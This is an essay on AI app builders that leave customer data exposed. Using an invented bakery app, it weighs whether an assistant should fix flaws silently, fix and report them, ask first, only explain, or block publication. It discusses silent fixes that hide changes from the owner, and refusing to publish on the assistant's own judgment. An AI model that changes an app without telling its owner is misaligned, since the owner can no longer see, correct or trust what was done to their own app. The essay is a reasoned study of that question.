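# Security flaws in apps built by non-experts: when an AI assistant should fix, ask or block

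## AI app builders, insecure apps and the possible responses

An AI app builder is a service that uses AI to write a working web application from a description in ordinary language. The app can be online the same afternoon. People call this "vibe coding" when the user leaves the code to the AI and judges the result only by whether it works. Lovable, a Swedish company, runs one of the best-known AI app builders. Supabase, which supplies the databases for many Lovable apps, says people start one million new projects on Lovable each week.

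The builder is the person who makes an app by instructing the AI, and usually cannot evaluate the code. The assistant is the AI system that writes and changes that code, together with the platform's automatic checks. The app holds its users' names, addresses and messages, but the users take no part in the conversation between the builder and the assistant.

Many apps built by non-experts expose data to strangers. An AI assistant that finds such a flaw can often fix it in moments. The difficulty is deciding whether to fix it unprompted, ask the builder first, explain the problem and leave it unfixed, or refuse to put the app online.

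### From a wish to a live app

People building an app on Lovable describe their idea, and the assistant works out what the app needs. It then creates the database tables, writes the access rules and sets up the server code without the user asking for any of them.

Lovable's *security best practices* describe three layers in the finished app. Browser code draws the pages and runs on each visitor's device, where the visitor can inspect, change or bypass it. Server code runs on the platform's machines and does the work that visitors should not control, such as processing payments. The database stores the app's data in tables, which Lovable likens to a structured spreadsheet, with one record per row and one detail per column. The app needs keys to connect these layers to each other and to outside services. A key is a string of characters that a program presents to prove it may use a service.

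Publishing an app on Lovable takes two clicks. The first opens a dialog that suggests a web address, shows who will be able to visit the site and runs a publish check, an automatic search for security problems. The second puts the app online. Lovable tells builders that the default settings work for most projects.

### A bakery's ordering app

In an invented example, a bakery owner asks an assistant for an app where customers can browse products and order them for delivery without making an account. The app should email a confirmation for each order and let staff look up their shifts. The assistant creates an "orders" table with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, a "menu" table with products and prices, a page for the staff rota, and a connection to an email service. The owner places a test order, the confirmation arrives, and the app goes online.

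Everything the owner can see works, but anyone on the internet can read the orders table. Anyone with the address can open the rota without logging in. The secret key for the email service is in the browser code, where any visitor can copy it. The menu table is also open to everyone, which is fine because the menu is meant to be public.

Row-level security determines whether a stranger can read the orders. It consists of database rules that control which users may read or change each row of a table. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a rule to a condition added to every request. Suppose the rule on the orders table lets only the owner's account read it. When the owner's page requests all the orders, the database adds "where the person asking is the owner" and returns them. A stranger who sends the same request gets an empty list.

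Without row-level security, the database does not check which rows a visitor may access. It still checks whether a whole class of visitor may use the table at all, but on Supabase projects that keep the older automatic permissions, even visitors who have not signed in pass that check for a new table and can read, change and delete its rows. Adding a login to the owner's order page would not help, because the page is browser code, and a stranger can skip it and query the database directly.

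The menu should also have a rule, one that lets everyone read it but only the owner change it. Supabase gives nearly the same rule for public announcements and reserves it for data meant to be public. An automatic check can have trouble telling an open menu from an open list of customers. The database check that Lovable runs before publication flags any rule that lets everyone in, so it could well report the menu. Such a report is a finding, meaning a possible flaw that has not been confirmed.

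Turning on row-level security is not automatically safe either. If the assistant turns it on without writing any rules, visitors' browsers cannot reach any data, so the menu goes blank and orders stop arriving. An order form needs something between full access and none. Lovable sets up contact and booking forms this way, so visitors can submit an entry but cannot read, change or delete one.

Keys cause a similar confusion because there are two kinds, and only one is dangerous to expose. Supabase's *API keys* compares the public ("publishable") key to one taped to a building's front door that opens only the lobby, and the secret key to a master key that the owner keeps. The bakery's browser code needs the public key to load the menu, so finding it there is not a flaw in itself. But row-level security determines which data someone can reach with that key, and at the bakery that includes the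 customers' orders.

The email key is a secret key. Lovable lists the key for Resend, an email service, among the values that must never reach the browser. Someone who copies the bakery's key could send mail through the bakery's account and leave the owner with the bill. Moving the key to the server does not disable copies already made. Lovable advises builders to treat any secret stored in browser code as compromised, so the owner, who holds the email account, also has to cancel the old key and issue a new one.

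The rota is harder to classify because the code looks the same whether the missing password is an oversight or the owner wanted staff to check their shifts on a phone without having to remember one.

### How common the flaws are

The most closely checked count comes from an audit of real apps by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub, the largest public code-sharing site, for traces of two AI coding tools, Lovable and Anthropic's Claude Code. They kept a project only if AI had written its first version and at least 90% of its later changes and lines of code. That left 9,041 apps, including 8,695 web apps, of which 984 were live. They audited 200 of the live apps, chosen at random.

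Two AI coding agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, examined every app and produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach each weak spot and tried a harmless probe on the live app, which cut the number to 1,287. Two authors then independently reviewed every remaining case and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, for a final count of 1,186.

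Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, with a median of six among those 182. The authors rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high in severity, but the share of apps with such a flaw may differ. The largest category was broken access control, where the app fails to check whether a person may see or do something, as with the bakery's open orders table. These flaws appeared in 64% of the apps.

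Checking eliminated about 44% of the 2,125 distinct candidates, though capable AI auditors had reported every one of them. An assistant that acted on each raw finding would spend much of its effort on things nobody could exploit.

The 91% figure describes the 200 apps in the sample much better than it describes apps made by people like the baker. The sample is open-source code on GitHub, made with two tools, and most small businesses do not publish their source code. Deng and colleagues also selected apps by how much of the code AI had written, not by whether the maker could read it. One of the tools, Claude Code, runs on the command line, and presumably a fair number of its users are programmers. Two findings give some reason to think the figure applies more widely. The rates were similarly high in the Lovable and Claude Code groups, and when the researchers replayed some of the original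 requests, the target flaw came back in about a quarter of runs.

Scans of live sites can cover apps that aren't on GitHub, but they check each app much less thoroughly. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) describes an early scan in which two employees of Replit, a Lovable competitor, checked 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's site and found 170 that let anyone read information about their users. The German security firm Crissy Field scanned 159,041 Lovable projects. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, 34,545 of them ran on Supabase, and 24,664 of those returned database records to a visitor who had not logged in.

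That is 71%, but it isn't the rate of flaws, because it would also count data meant to be public, like the bakery's menu. A better guide is the number of sites where the researchers could read email addresses. There were 7,403, roughly one in five of those on Supabase, though some of the addresses may be contact details that the owners meant to publish. Restaurants and event organisers had a clearer flaw, almost the same as the bakery's. They had left tens of thousands of orders and tickets readable, with phone numbers and postal addresses.

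The security firm UpGuard examined about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase and found 16,326 databases with publicly readable tables, more than half of them containing personal data. This proportion is much lower than Crissy Field's, but the two firms sampled too differently for the rates to be compared. Part of the cause may be how AI assistants create tables. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) reports that Supabase now turns on row-level security by default for tables made in its visual editor, but not for those made through its programming interface, which AI assistants use. Supabase's security chief replied that its projects are secure by default and that customers control their own configuration.

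Open pages like the rota are also common. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* reports that RedAccess, another security firm, found some 5,000 AI-built apps with virtually no security or login. It is not known how many of their makers wanted them to be open.

The evidence on leaked keys is thinner. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports 1,748 working keys exposed across 10 million popular websites, for 12 months on average, but few of those sites are likely to resemble a non-expert's first app. Lovable said in *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025) that it was stopping around 1,200 private keys a day from going straight into code. So the mistake was common while apps were being written, and at least one platform was catching many cases, but the number it missed could be large or small.

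### Five responses

Suppose the assistant discovers the open orders table just before the bakery's app goes online. It can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | Change to the app | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fix | Closes the table to strangers and does not mention it | Made without asking | Nothing |
| Unprompted fix with a report | Closes the table, then tells the owner what it changed | Made without asking | What changed and why |
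| Question | Asks the owner who should be able to read the orders, and waits | Depends on the answer | That there is a choice to make |
| Explanation only | Describes the problem and leaves the table as it is | None | That the problem exists |
| Block | Refuses to put the app online while the table is open | None until someone repairs it | At the least, that publication has stopped |

In both a silent fix and a reported fix, the assistant acts without waiting for permission, and the change it makes to a table can be identical. The owner is told only about the reported one. Acting without asking and acting without telling are separate choices, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the other. Suppose the bakery's delivery driver had been reading addresses from the open table through a page without a login. After the fix, the driver's page is empty. An owner who received a report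 can connect the two events and ask for the driver to have access, but an owner who didn't has a broken app and no idea why. The assistant could have prevented that harm by reporting the fix, without asking beforehand.

An assistant can also ask permission without disclosing what it did. It might ask "Shall I improve your app's security?", receive a yes, and never tell the owner which tables it closed.

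One app may call for several responses at once. The assistant could close the orders table and report it, ask about the rota, move the email key to the server while explaining that the owner must replace it, and leave the menu alone. It could also block publication until the owner answers a question.

Most of these responses already exist in commercial products. Lovable has an optional setting that fixes certain security findings while the builder works on something else. Builders can also choose to have Lovable show them the proposed SQL (database commands) and wait for approval before it makes database changes that could break a published app. When the publish check turns up critical findings, Lovable lists some of them beside a "Publish anyway" button, and company account administrators can replace that warning with a block. Lovable also tells builders that they are still responsible for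 their app's security, whatever its checks find or miss.

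## Whose decision a security fix is

Lovable says builders are responsible for their apps' security, which suggests that they should approve the fixes too. But the bakery owner cannot read the code, and approval from someone who doesn't know what they are approving looks worthless. This leads to an argument for fixing flaws without asking. Asking permission respects a person's authority only if the answer amounts to consent, and someone who has never heard of row-level security cannot consent to turning it on. On this argument, the assistant gains nothing by asking and may as well restrict access to the orders table on its own judgment.

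The argument is right about a badly worded prompt, but its conclusion does not follow. A better argument for closing the table starts from the customers instead of the owner, and it would hold even if the owner were a professional programmer.

### What valid consent requires

Bioethicists have studied consent more closely than most people because doctors need permission from patients who know far less about medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself, which they analyse as a kind of authorisation. Beauchamp and James Childress use a longer version of the list in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Suppose the assistant shows the bakery owner only the prompt "Enable row-level security? Yes/No".

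| Condition | What it requires | How the prompt does |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person asking supplies the facts that matter to the decision | Fails. It mentions neither the readable addresses nor the risk that a careless fix stops orders arriving |
| Understanding | The person deciding grasps what they are agreeing to and what is likely to follow | Fails for almost any non-expert. "Security" sounds good, so "Yes" is a guess |
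| Voluntariness | Nobody controls the answer through coercion or manipulation | Usually passes, though a screen that hid the "No" button would not |
| Competence | The person is able to make this kind of decision | Passes, if the decision is about who may read the orders |
| Authorisation | The person actively permits a particular act and takes responsibility for it | Doubtful, because "Yes" fits several different changes |

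Faden and Beauchamp's understanding condition requires substantial but not complete understanding. A patient can consent to heart surgery without knowing the surgeon's technique, as long as they know roughly what will happen, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The owner could likewise know these things about the orders table without learning SQL.

A lack of understanding and a lack of competence call for different remedies. Competence is an ability, and bioethicists judge it for the task at hand. Somebody else decides for a patient who lacks it, but if a competent patient lacks information, the doctor has to supply it. The bakery owner decides every working day who may see a customer's address (the driver may, the next person in the queue may not). The owner is therefore competent to decide who should read the orders, but lacks the information to do so.

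An owner who clicks "Yes" to "enabling row-level security" has not specified which of two changes they are authorising. Enabling it without any rules would break the shop, while enabling it with suitable rules would only close the leak.

Faden and Beauchamp also separate autonomous authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. A click on this prompt could be consent in the institutional sense. The platform could store a record of it, but the record would prove only that the owner clicked. The prompt would be defective even for an owner who read it carefully. How people respond to such prompts in practice is a separate, empirical question.

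### Why bad consent does not hand the decision to the assistant

A patient who nods at an explanation in Latin hasn't consented to the operation, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate as he thinks best. He has to explain it again in a language the patient speaks. An assistant likewise has to explain a security decision in terms the user understands. A baker can answer this question about the same table: "Anyone on the internet can read your customers' names and addresses. Should anyone besides you and your staff be able to?"

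The medical comparison also undermines the argument because a doctor ordinarily may not treat a patient without valid consent. If the owner's "Yes" is invalid, the assistant has no permission to change the table, which is the opposite of what the argument set out to show. But an owner who clicks "No" has not made an informed decision to expose customers' addresses either, and never chose an open table, because the assistant created it without asking. Since the owner has not validly authorised either state of the table, the assistant cannot use the theory of consent alone to decide which one to leave in place.

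Doctors treat patients without consent in emergencies, typically when the patient is unconscious and delay would do serious harm. The assistant can ask an owner who is typing to it for consent, so the comparison fits better when a check finds addresses exposed in a live app at three in the morning, when the owner is probably asleep.

People also exercise the right to decide by handing decisions over. Patients can waive the explanation and leave the choice to their doctor, a practice that Beauchamp and Childress discuss. A driver who tells a mechanic to make the brakes safe needs to understand the job and its limits, but does not approve each part. The job includes replacing worn brake pads but not removing the back seats. A good mechanic would also phone before keeping a bakery's van over a weekend when the bakery needs it for deliveries.

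The bakery owner delegated nearly all the technical work by describing the app in ordinary language. Nobody asked the owner before leaving the orders table open, so it would be strange to require the owner's approval to close it. A builder can define the job more exactly by granting a standing permission in advance, but even without one, a request for an ordering app gives the assistant a good deal of authority.

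Still, the comparison with doctors and mechanics makes the assistant seem more trustworthy than it is. Doctors hold licences, and patients can sue them. A driver soon finds out whether the brakes work. But the bakery's order page looks the same to the owner whether the database table is open or closed, so the owner can't tell a good fix from a bad one, or from no fix at all. Mechanics list their work on the invoice, and the assistant has even more reason to do so, since its list may be the only evidence the owner ever gets.

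### Paternalism towards the builder

Another defense of the unprompted fix is that it protects the owner from a mistake. A leak could damage the bakery's reputation or lead to a complaint to the data protection authority. This defense is paternalistic, meaning it justifies interfering with someone on the grounds that it is for their own good.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from choices they make knowingly and freely. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is substantially non-voluntary, for example because the person doesn't know a crucial fact, or temporarily, to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind. He doubted that the soft kind was paternalism at all, since it stops people only from doing what they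 have not truly chosen.

The usual illustration comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. Mill thought an officer may seize him and turn him back if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. People often leave out the condition about time when they retell the story. If there is time, the officer should warn him instead, and a man who knows the danger may generally cross.

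An owner about to publish the orders table without knowing it is open is like the man at the bridge. Soft paternalism supports holding publication briefly to explain the problem. It gives weaker support to a permanent change made while the owner is at the keyboard, and none to a silent fix, which leaves the owner as ignorant as before. But Feinberg thought the standard for a voluntary choice should rise with the size and permanence of the possible harm. Once a stranger has copied an address, nobody can undo it, so the assistant has good reason not to accept a quick "No".

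When a security flaw could harm only the app's owner, the assistant should accept the owner's informed decision. Suppose a bakery owner wants the shop's daily takings on a page without a login, hears that competitors could read it, and says that's fine. The figures concern no one else. Locking the page anyway would be hard paternalism, and it would be wrong even if competitors did read the figures.

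Better explanations have a limit, which the law professor Daniel Solove described in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He wrote that people who agree to the use of their own data seldom read privacy notices, often fail to understand them, and lack the background to judge the consequences. Even well-informed people face too many organisations to manage each one separately, and cannot foresee what someone might learn by combining pieces of data that look harmless alone. Solove did not conclude that regulators should choose for everyone, because that would take away choices people may want to make. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposed that the law treat most privacy consent as a weak and doubtful permission, and hold companies to certain duties whatever people have agreed to.

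Builders face the same problem of numbers. The audit by Deng and colleagues started from more than ten distinct candidate flaws per app, before anyone had checked which were real. A baker might think carefully about one well-explained question, but I would not expect them to give much thought to the eleventh.

### Customers cannot agree through the owner

The people Solove discusses were deciding about their own data. In the bakery's case, the data is about the customers, and nobody is asking them. They gave their addresses to get bread delivered. If strangers read the orders table, the customers bear most of the harm, and the owner's permission cannot replace theirs.

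Protecting the customers is therefore not paternalism towards the owner. Feinberg treated harm to others as a good reason, separate from paternalism, for limiting what people may do (*Harm to Others*, 1984). Consent can stop a harm from being a wrong, but only if it comes from the person harmed. An owner who understood row-level security would have no more right to expose the addresses than one who had never heard of it. This makes the argument stronger than the one from consent, which would no longer apply once the owner understood the security flaw.

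However, it does not settle what the assistant may do. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and states that restrict people's conduct have courts and appeals, which an assistant lacks. Refusing to help publish the addresses is also a smaller step than altering the owner's app, since nobody has to take part in harming other people. But the assistant wrote the open table, so it has a stronger reason to fix it than an outsider would, just as an electrician who discovers that their own wiring is dangerous has a stronger reason to repair it than a neighbour who notices it.

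The app belongs to the owner, who will have to answer for it. That is a strong reason to tell the owner about every change, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for things that others conceal from them. But it is a poor reason to leave the addresses exposed, just as owning a restaurant and choosing its menu does not give someone the right to serve unsafe food.

A more serious reply is that the assistant may misunderstand what the app is for. A noticeboard for lost pets needs strangers to be able to read the owners' phone numbers. The bakery's menu needs to be public, and its delivery driver needs customers' addresses, so a fix that blocked access to either would hurt the customers it was supposed to protect. Concern for the app's users is therefore also a reason to avoid a wrong fix. How much this matters depends on the data. A bakery might well want an open rota, but it is hard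 to think of one that needs the whole internet to read its customers' home addresses.

Unrequested changes can also reduce the builder's control. A programmer can inspect the code to see what the assistant did, but the bakery owner knows the app only from using it and reading the assistant's reports. If the app keeps changing without explanation, it soon stops feeling like the owner's own. The owner might switch off the checks or move to a service that interferes less. But the owner would hardly trust the assistant more after learning that it had noticed the leak and left it there. Concern about trust is a reason to avoid silent or needless fixes, but not a reason to avoid closing the orders table and telling the owner.

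### What Anthropic asks of Claude

The AI companies whose models can do this work have published their own answers, at least in outline. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from people whose interests it should consider. If an app builder ran on Claude, the platform would be an "operator" and the bakery owner a "user", and both would be principals, but the bakery's customers would not be.

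One passage applies directly to flaws that Claude finds during other work. A user who asks for one repair probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix) other bugs it notices". Suppose the owner asks Claude to correct a typo in the confirmation email, and Claude sees that the orders table is open. Claude must then mention the open table. The words "not necessarily" mean that Claude may also fix it but doesn't have to.

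The example fits a programmer better than a baker. A programmer who hears about a bug can fix it, postpone it or decide that it isn't one. A baker can do little except ask Claude to fix it, so pointing out the bug amounts to asking for permission, and a poor explanation would bring back all the faults of the yes/no prompt. The passage also doesn't separately address bugs that harm someone other than the user.

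A different part of the text supports a fix more strongly. Anthropic wants Claude to respect standards that users would not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. Someone who asks for an ordering app presumably expects it to keep customers' addresses private. On that reading, restricting access to the table of addresses is part of the original request, and Claude should do it from the start without asking. Fixing an exposed table later would also be part of that request.

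Anthropic also asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude dislikes, Claude can voice its concerns but should do as the user wishes. The bakery's opening hours and page design are plainly within the owner's purview. The customers' addresses are only partly within it, and Anthropic doesn't say how to divide a decision that belongs to two parties. Claude should also consider the interests of people who are not its principals. Anthropic's example is a negotiation, in which Claude is honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. Unlike the other side in a negotiation, the bakery's customers can't speak up, because they don't know the conversation is taking place.

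Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, as with the rota. When a scanner flags a table, Claude should treat any instructions in the result as information, not as a command. It may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. A scanner flagging the public menu would be a fair example of such evidence, since Claude built the menu for customers to read.

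Anthropic deliberately leaves much of this to Claude's judgment, since it generally prefers judgment to strict rules. It also ranks ethical conduct, including avoiding harm, above helpfulness when the two conflict. Operators can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's policies, so a platform could presumably tell Claude to restrict access to any table of customer addresses. Bakery owners would then get more predictable treatment than if Claude decided afresh in each conversation.

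### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company replaced the August 2026 text on 29 October, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. The two principles that matter most for the orders table both date from September 2025.

The first limits an agent's scope. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed contract. The assistant needs the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" about what it may do, which intermediate goals it may pursue and how much it may spend. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the October 2026 version requires the model to propose definite terms, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, before it books a business trip to London.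 The model may not go beyond those terms, even when doing so would serve the user.

For the bakery, the answer depends almost entirely on how "implicit" is read. An owner who asked for a whole ordering app has plausibly agreed to whatever makes it safe to use, but one who asked only for a new button colour has agreed to much less, and a database repair could fall outside the scope however useful it was. Clubic's account concerns actions that would benefit the user. The orders table is difficult because the account doesn't cover an action outside the agreed terms that would protect somebody else.

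The other principle concerns side effects. In the 2025 summary, OpenAI asked the assistant to minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and disrupt as little as possible. Publishing the app is also an action, and it would expose people's addresses to strangers. The owner can reopen a closed table in a minute, but can't undo the copying of the addresses. The principle therefore favours closing the table or delaying publication, rather than leaving the table alone, provided that the assistant reports what it did.

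The October revision made this a "user-level" principle and gave clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the principle was previously at the root level, where no one can override it, and that users can explicitly override principles at the new level. An owner might therefore be able to tell the assistant to publish and ignore the side effects. Thezvi also found that the explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information". That phrase most naturally describes a model that itself reveals someone's data. A model that writes an open database table and then puts it online comes close to that, but applying the rule to the bakery takes some interpretation.

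OpenAI's revised text, as quoted by thezvi, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. An assistant's confidence that the owner would agree therefore doesn't justify a silent fix. An example reported by Infobae suggests that disclosing the assumption is better. When comparing job offers, the model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. An assistant could likewise assume that the orders are private, close the table to the public, state the assumption and offer to undo the change.

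Another example in the Spec shows a protective step that the model should not take without asking. A user wants chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The model should raise the allergy with the user and ask whether to add a note to the order. Ordering without raising it is wrong, and so is adding the note without asking, because that gives the restaurant private health information. Both the risk and the private information are the user's own, so asking first protects the user's safety and privacy. With the orders table, asking first protects the owner's control but leaves the customers at risk until the owner answers.

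OpenAI has long wanted its models to ask when a wrong assumption would matter. An earlier version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes every file. "Make my app secure" could go wrong in a similar way if the assistant locked the menu and the rota along with the orders. The current version also addresses people outside the conversation. One of its core values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), and the customers clearly qualify. When care for them conflicts with the agreed scope, the assistant must rely largely on judgment, as Claude must.

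Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow the new Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. A platform that wants the orders table closed every time should test for that rather than rely on the published text.

### Purposes, means and other people's exposure

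These arguments support dividing the decision into parts. The builder decides what the app is for, including what the bakery sells, whether customers need accounts, and whether the driver sees the addresses. The assistant can't find these answers in the code, and being skilled with databases doesn't entitle it to choose them. The builder keeps the right to make these choices even if they misunderstand a technical question.

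The builder can leave the technical methods to the assistant, and has usually done so by asking for an app in ordinary language. The assistant then chooses the database rule that keeps strangers away from the orders, as a mechanic chooses brake pads. The builder is entitled to know what the assistant did and to change it, but does not need to approve each line of code.

When a flaw exposes other people's data, it limits what both the owner and the assistant may decide. If the owner understands the leak and still wants every customer's address open to the internet, the assistant can decline to publish the app, because the addresses belong partly to the customers. Even when the owner leaves the fix to the assistant, it cannot take the quickest route if that leaves the addresses readable. The limit covers only the exposure, so finding an open orders table does not entitle the assistant to add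 customer accounts or redesign the checkout.

The rota is still a hard case under this division. The owner may decide that staff should check their shifts without a password, and the assistant may choose how, perhaps with a private link that strangers could not guess. But the page shows when named people will be at work, and they are not in the conversation either. If the owner doesn't know whether the staff would mind, someone at the bakery will have to ask them.

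## What happens when the decision is left to the builder

Suppose the assistant finds that the orders table is open and leaves the decision to the bakery owner. It could ask permission to close the table, show a warning, add a line to the end of a long message, or write a comment in code that the owner will never open. Customers are safer only if the owner acts on the message, and the oldest good evidence on how people respond to such messages comes from web browsers.

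### How people treated browser warnings

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document that the browser checks. When the check fails, an impostor may have got between the visitor and the site, but far more often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up badly. The browser cannot tell these cases apart, so it lets the visitor decide whether to continue, though the visitor has probably never heard of certificates.

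In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Joshua Sunshine and colleagues tested five versions of a browser warning about unsafe connections on 100 people. One task was to log in to their own bank, and 18 of the 20 participants who saw Internet Explorer 7's warning went ahead, as did 18 of the 20 who saw Firefox 2's. Firefox 3 made people take several steps to get past the warning, and 11 of 20 still did. About half of those who saw the researchers' own redesigned warnings also went ahead. The researchers concluded that browsers should block unsafe connections and not warn about harmless ones, so that people see fewer warnings.

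People may take more risks in a laboratory than at home, because they have a task to finish and may trust the university to keep them safe. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt avoided this problem in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) by using data that Chrome and Firefox collected during ordinary browsing, covering more than 25 million warnings. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

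People do heed some security warnings, contrary to popular belief. They heeded most of the malware warnings, which were usually correct and described a danger they could picture. The difference in how often Chrome and Firefox users heeded certificate warnings suggests that a warning's design matters too, although the two browsers may also have had different kinds of users.

Most of the people observed in both studies were not security experts, so they are better stand-ins for a baker than the programmers in later research. But their decision was easier, because heeding a malware warning only requires closing the page. An owner who heeds a warning about an open orders table still needs somebody to fix it.

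### When ignoring advice is reasonable

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time and effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley calculated that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the value of their time would be about a hundred times greater than all phishing losses. He also argued that practically every certificate warning was a false alarm, which would make it reasonable for people to learn to click through them.

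A builder's time is limited in the same way. Deng and colleagues' audit found about ten candidate flaws per app. A baker who read about each for ten minutes would spend nearly two hours before fixing anything.

Two parts of Herley's argument do not apply well to the bakery, though. First, false alarms were less of a problem in that audit. More than half of the candidates turned out to be exploitable, so a builder who dismissed them all would usually be wrong, although a quicker scan could easily produce more false alarms. Second, Herley was weighing users' effort against losses from attacks on those same users, whereas the bakery owner would spend the two hours and customers would get most of the benefit. An owner could therefore ignore the findings for understandable reasons and still leave other people badly exposed.

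### How programmers respond

Users of the AI coding tool Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test, 1,053 paid testers were shown a plainly dangerous command in place of one request per session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

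The approval rate alone is weak evidence that people stop reading, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. The planted command is better evidence, but the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic does not say whether they could program. The rejected plans are harder to interpret, because people may think more carefully about a description of upcoming work than about a single command, or they may have wanted something different from what Claude proposed.

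An explicit warning works better than a bare request, at least with professionals. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers the job of storing passwords. A well-made app keeps only a scrambled version of each password, so that a thief who copies the database cannot read them. In three of the four conditions, the developers had a ChatGPT-like chatbot that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can crack quickly. Security prompts, warnings and published guidelines all made the developers more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those who learned that the AI's suggestion was insecure accepted a weak version. They wrongly believed it was secure, and many were confident that it was.

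That result is more encouraging than the one from the browser laboratory, since roughly two-thirds of the people who received a notice did not accept the weak code. But the participants were paid developers working on passwords, which most of them had probably dealt with before. A baker who reads "MD5 is insecure" cannot judge whether the replacement is any better.

Telling people that security matters, without pointing to a particular flaw, seems to achieve much less. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional Java developers completed two tasks, one with GitHub's Copilot and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers in advance that they would judge the code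 on security as well as on whether it worked.

None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Copilot did help developers get their code working, with 20 of 22 completing the Gmail task with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Afterwards, three said the code they had written with Copilot was insecure, and eight said this about the code they had written alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rest seem to have felt reassured because their code worked.

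The two developers who raised security got different results. One asked Copilot to review the Gmail code from a security perspective. Copilot's recommendations included storing the login credentials in encrypted form, but the developer ended the task without doing so. The other asked Copilot to double-check its work "and make changes if required". Copilot then replaced code that would have trusted any certificate, including an impostor's.

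Two people cannot prove much, but Mousavi and colleagues then took 38 saved conversations and ended each with a request to review and improve the code. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the connection could use an outdated encryption standard. It fixed only 42% of the cases in which the code failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate, and in nearly half of the rest it offered advice without changing anything. On the Gmail task, it never mentioned several of the flaws. The version they tested ran on GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current assistants.

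In an even smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini. Although they had just discussed security, at least 12 of the 14 left it out of their first request (the paper says 12 in one place and 14 in another). Only two caught a flaw that the task description had not mentioned.

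One of those two read the code for a profile page and saw that it accepted whatever user number the visitor sent without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. A non-expert, such as a baker, could not have found the flaw this way. The other engineer fixed the bug in the task and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, which takes no programming skill but does require thinking to ask. The AI raised the risk of attackers overwhelming the service with traffic, which had not occurred to the engineer.

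Years of experience did not reliably predict who would catch a flaw, although the sample is far too small to rule out a difference. The low stakes may also have mattered. One engineer who was satisfied with the AI's output said he would not have been satisfied with it at work.

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) found that explicitly telling participants to store passwords securely could steer them towards doing so. The participants, 21 computer science students and 80 freelance developers, wrote the code that registers new users. A company can give its developers this instruction, but a bakery owner working alone has nobody to give them this instruction.

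### Builders who cannot read code

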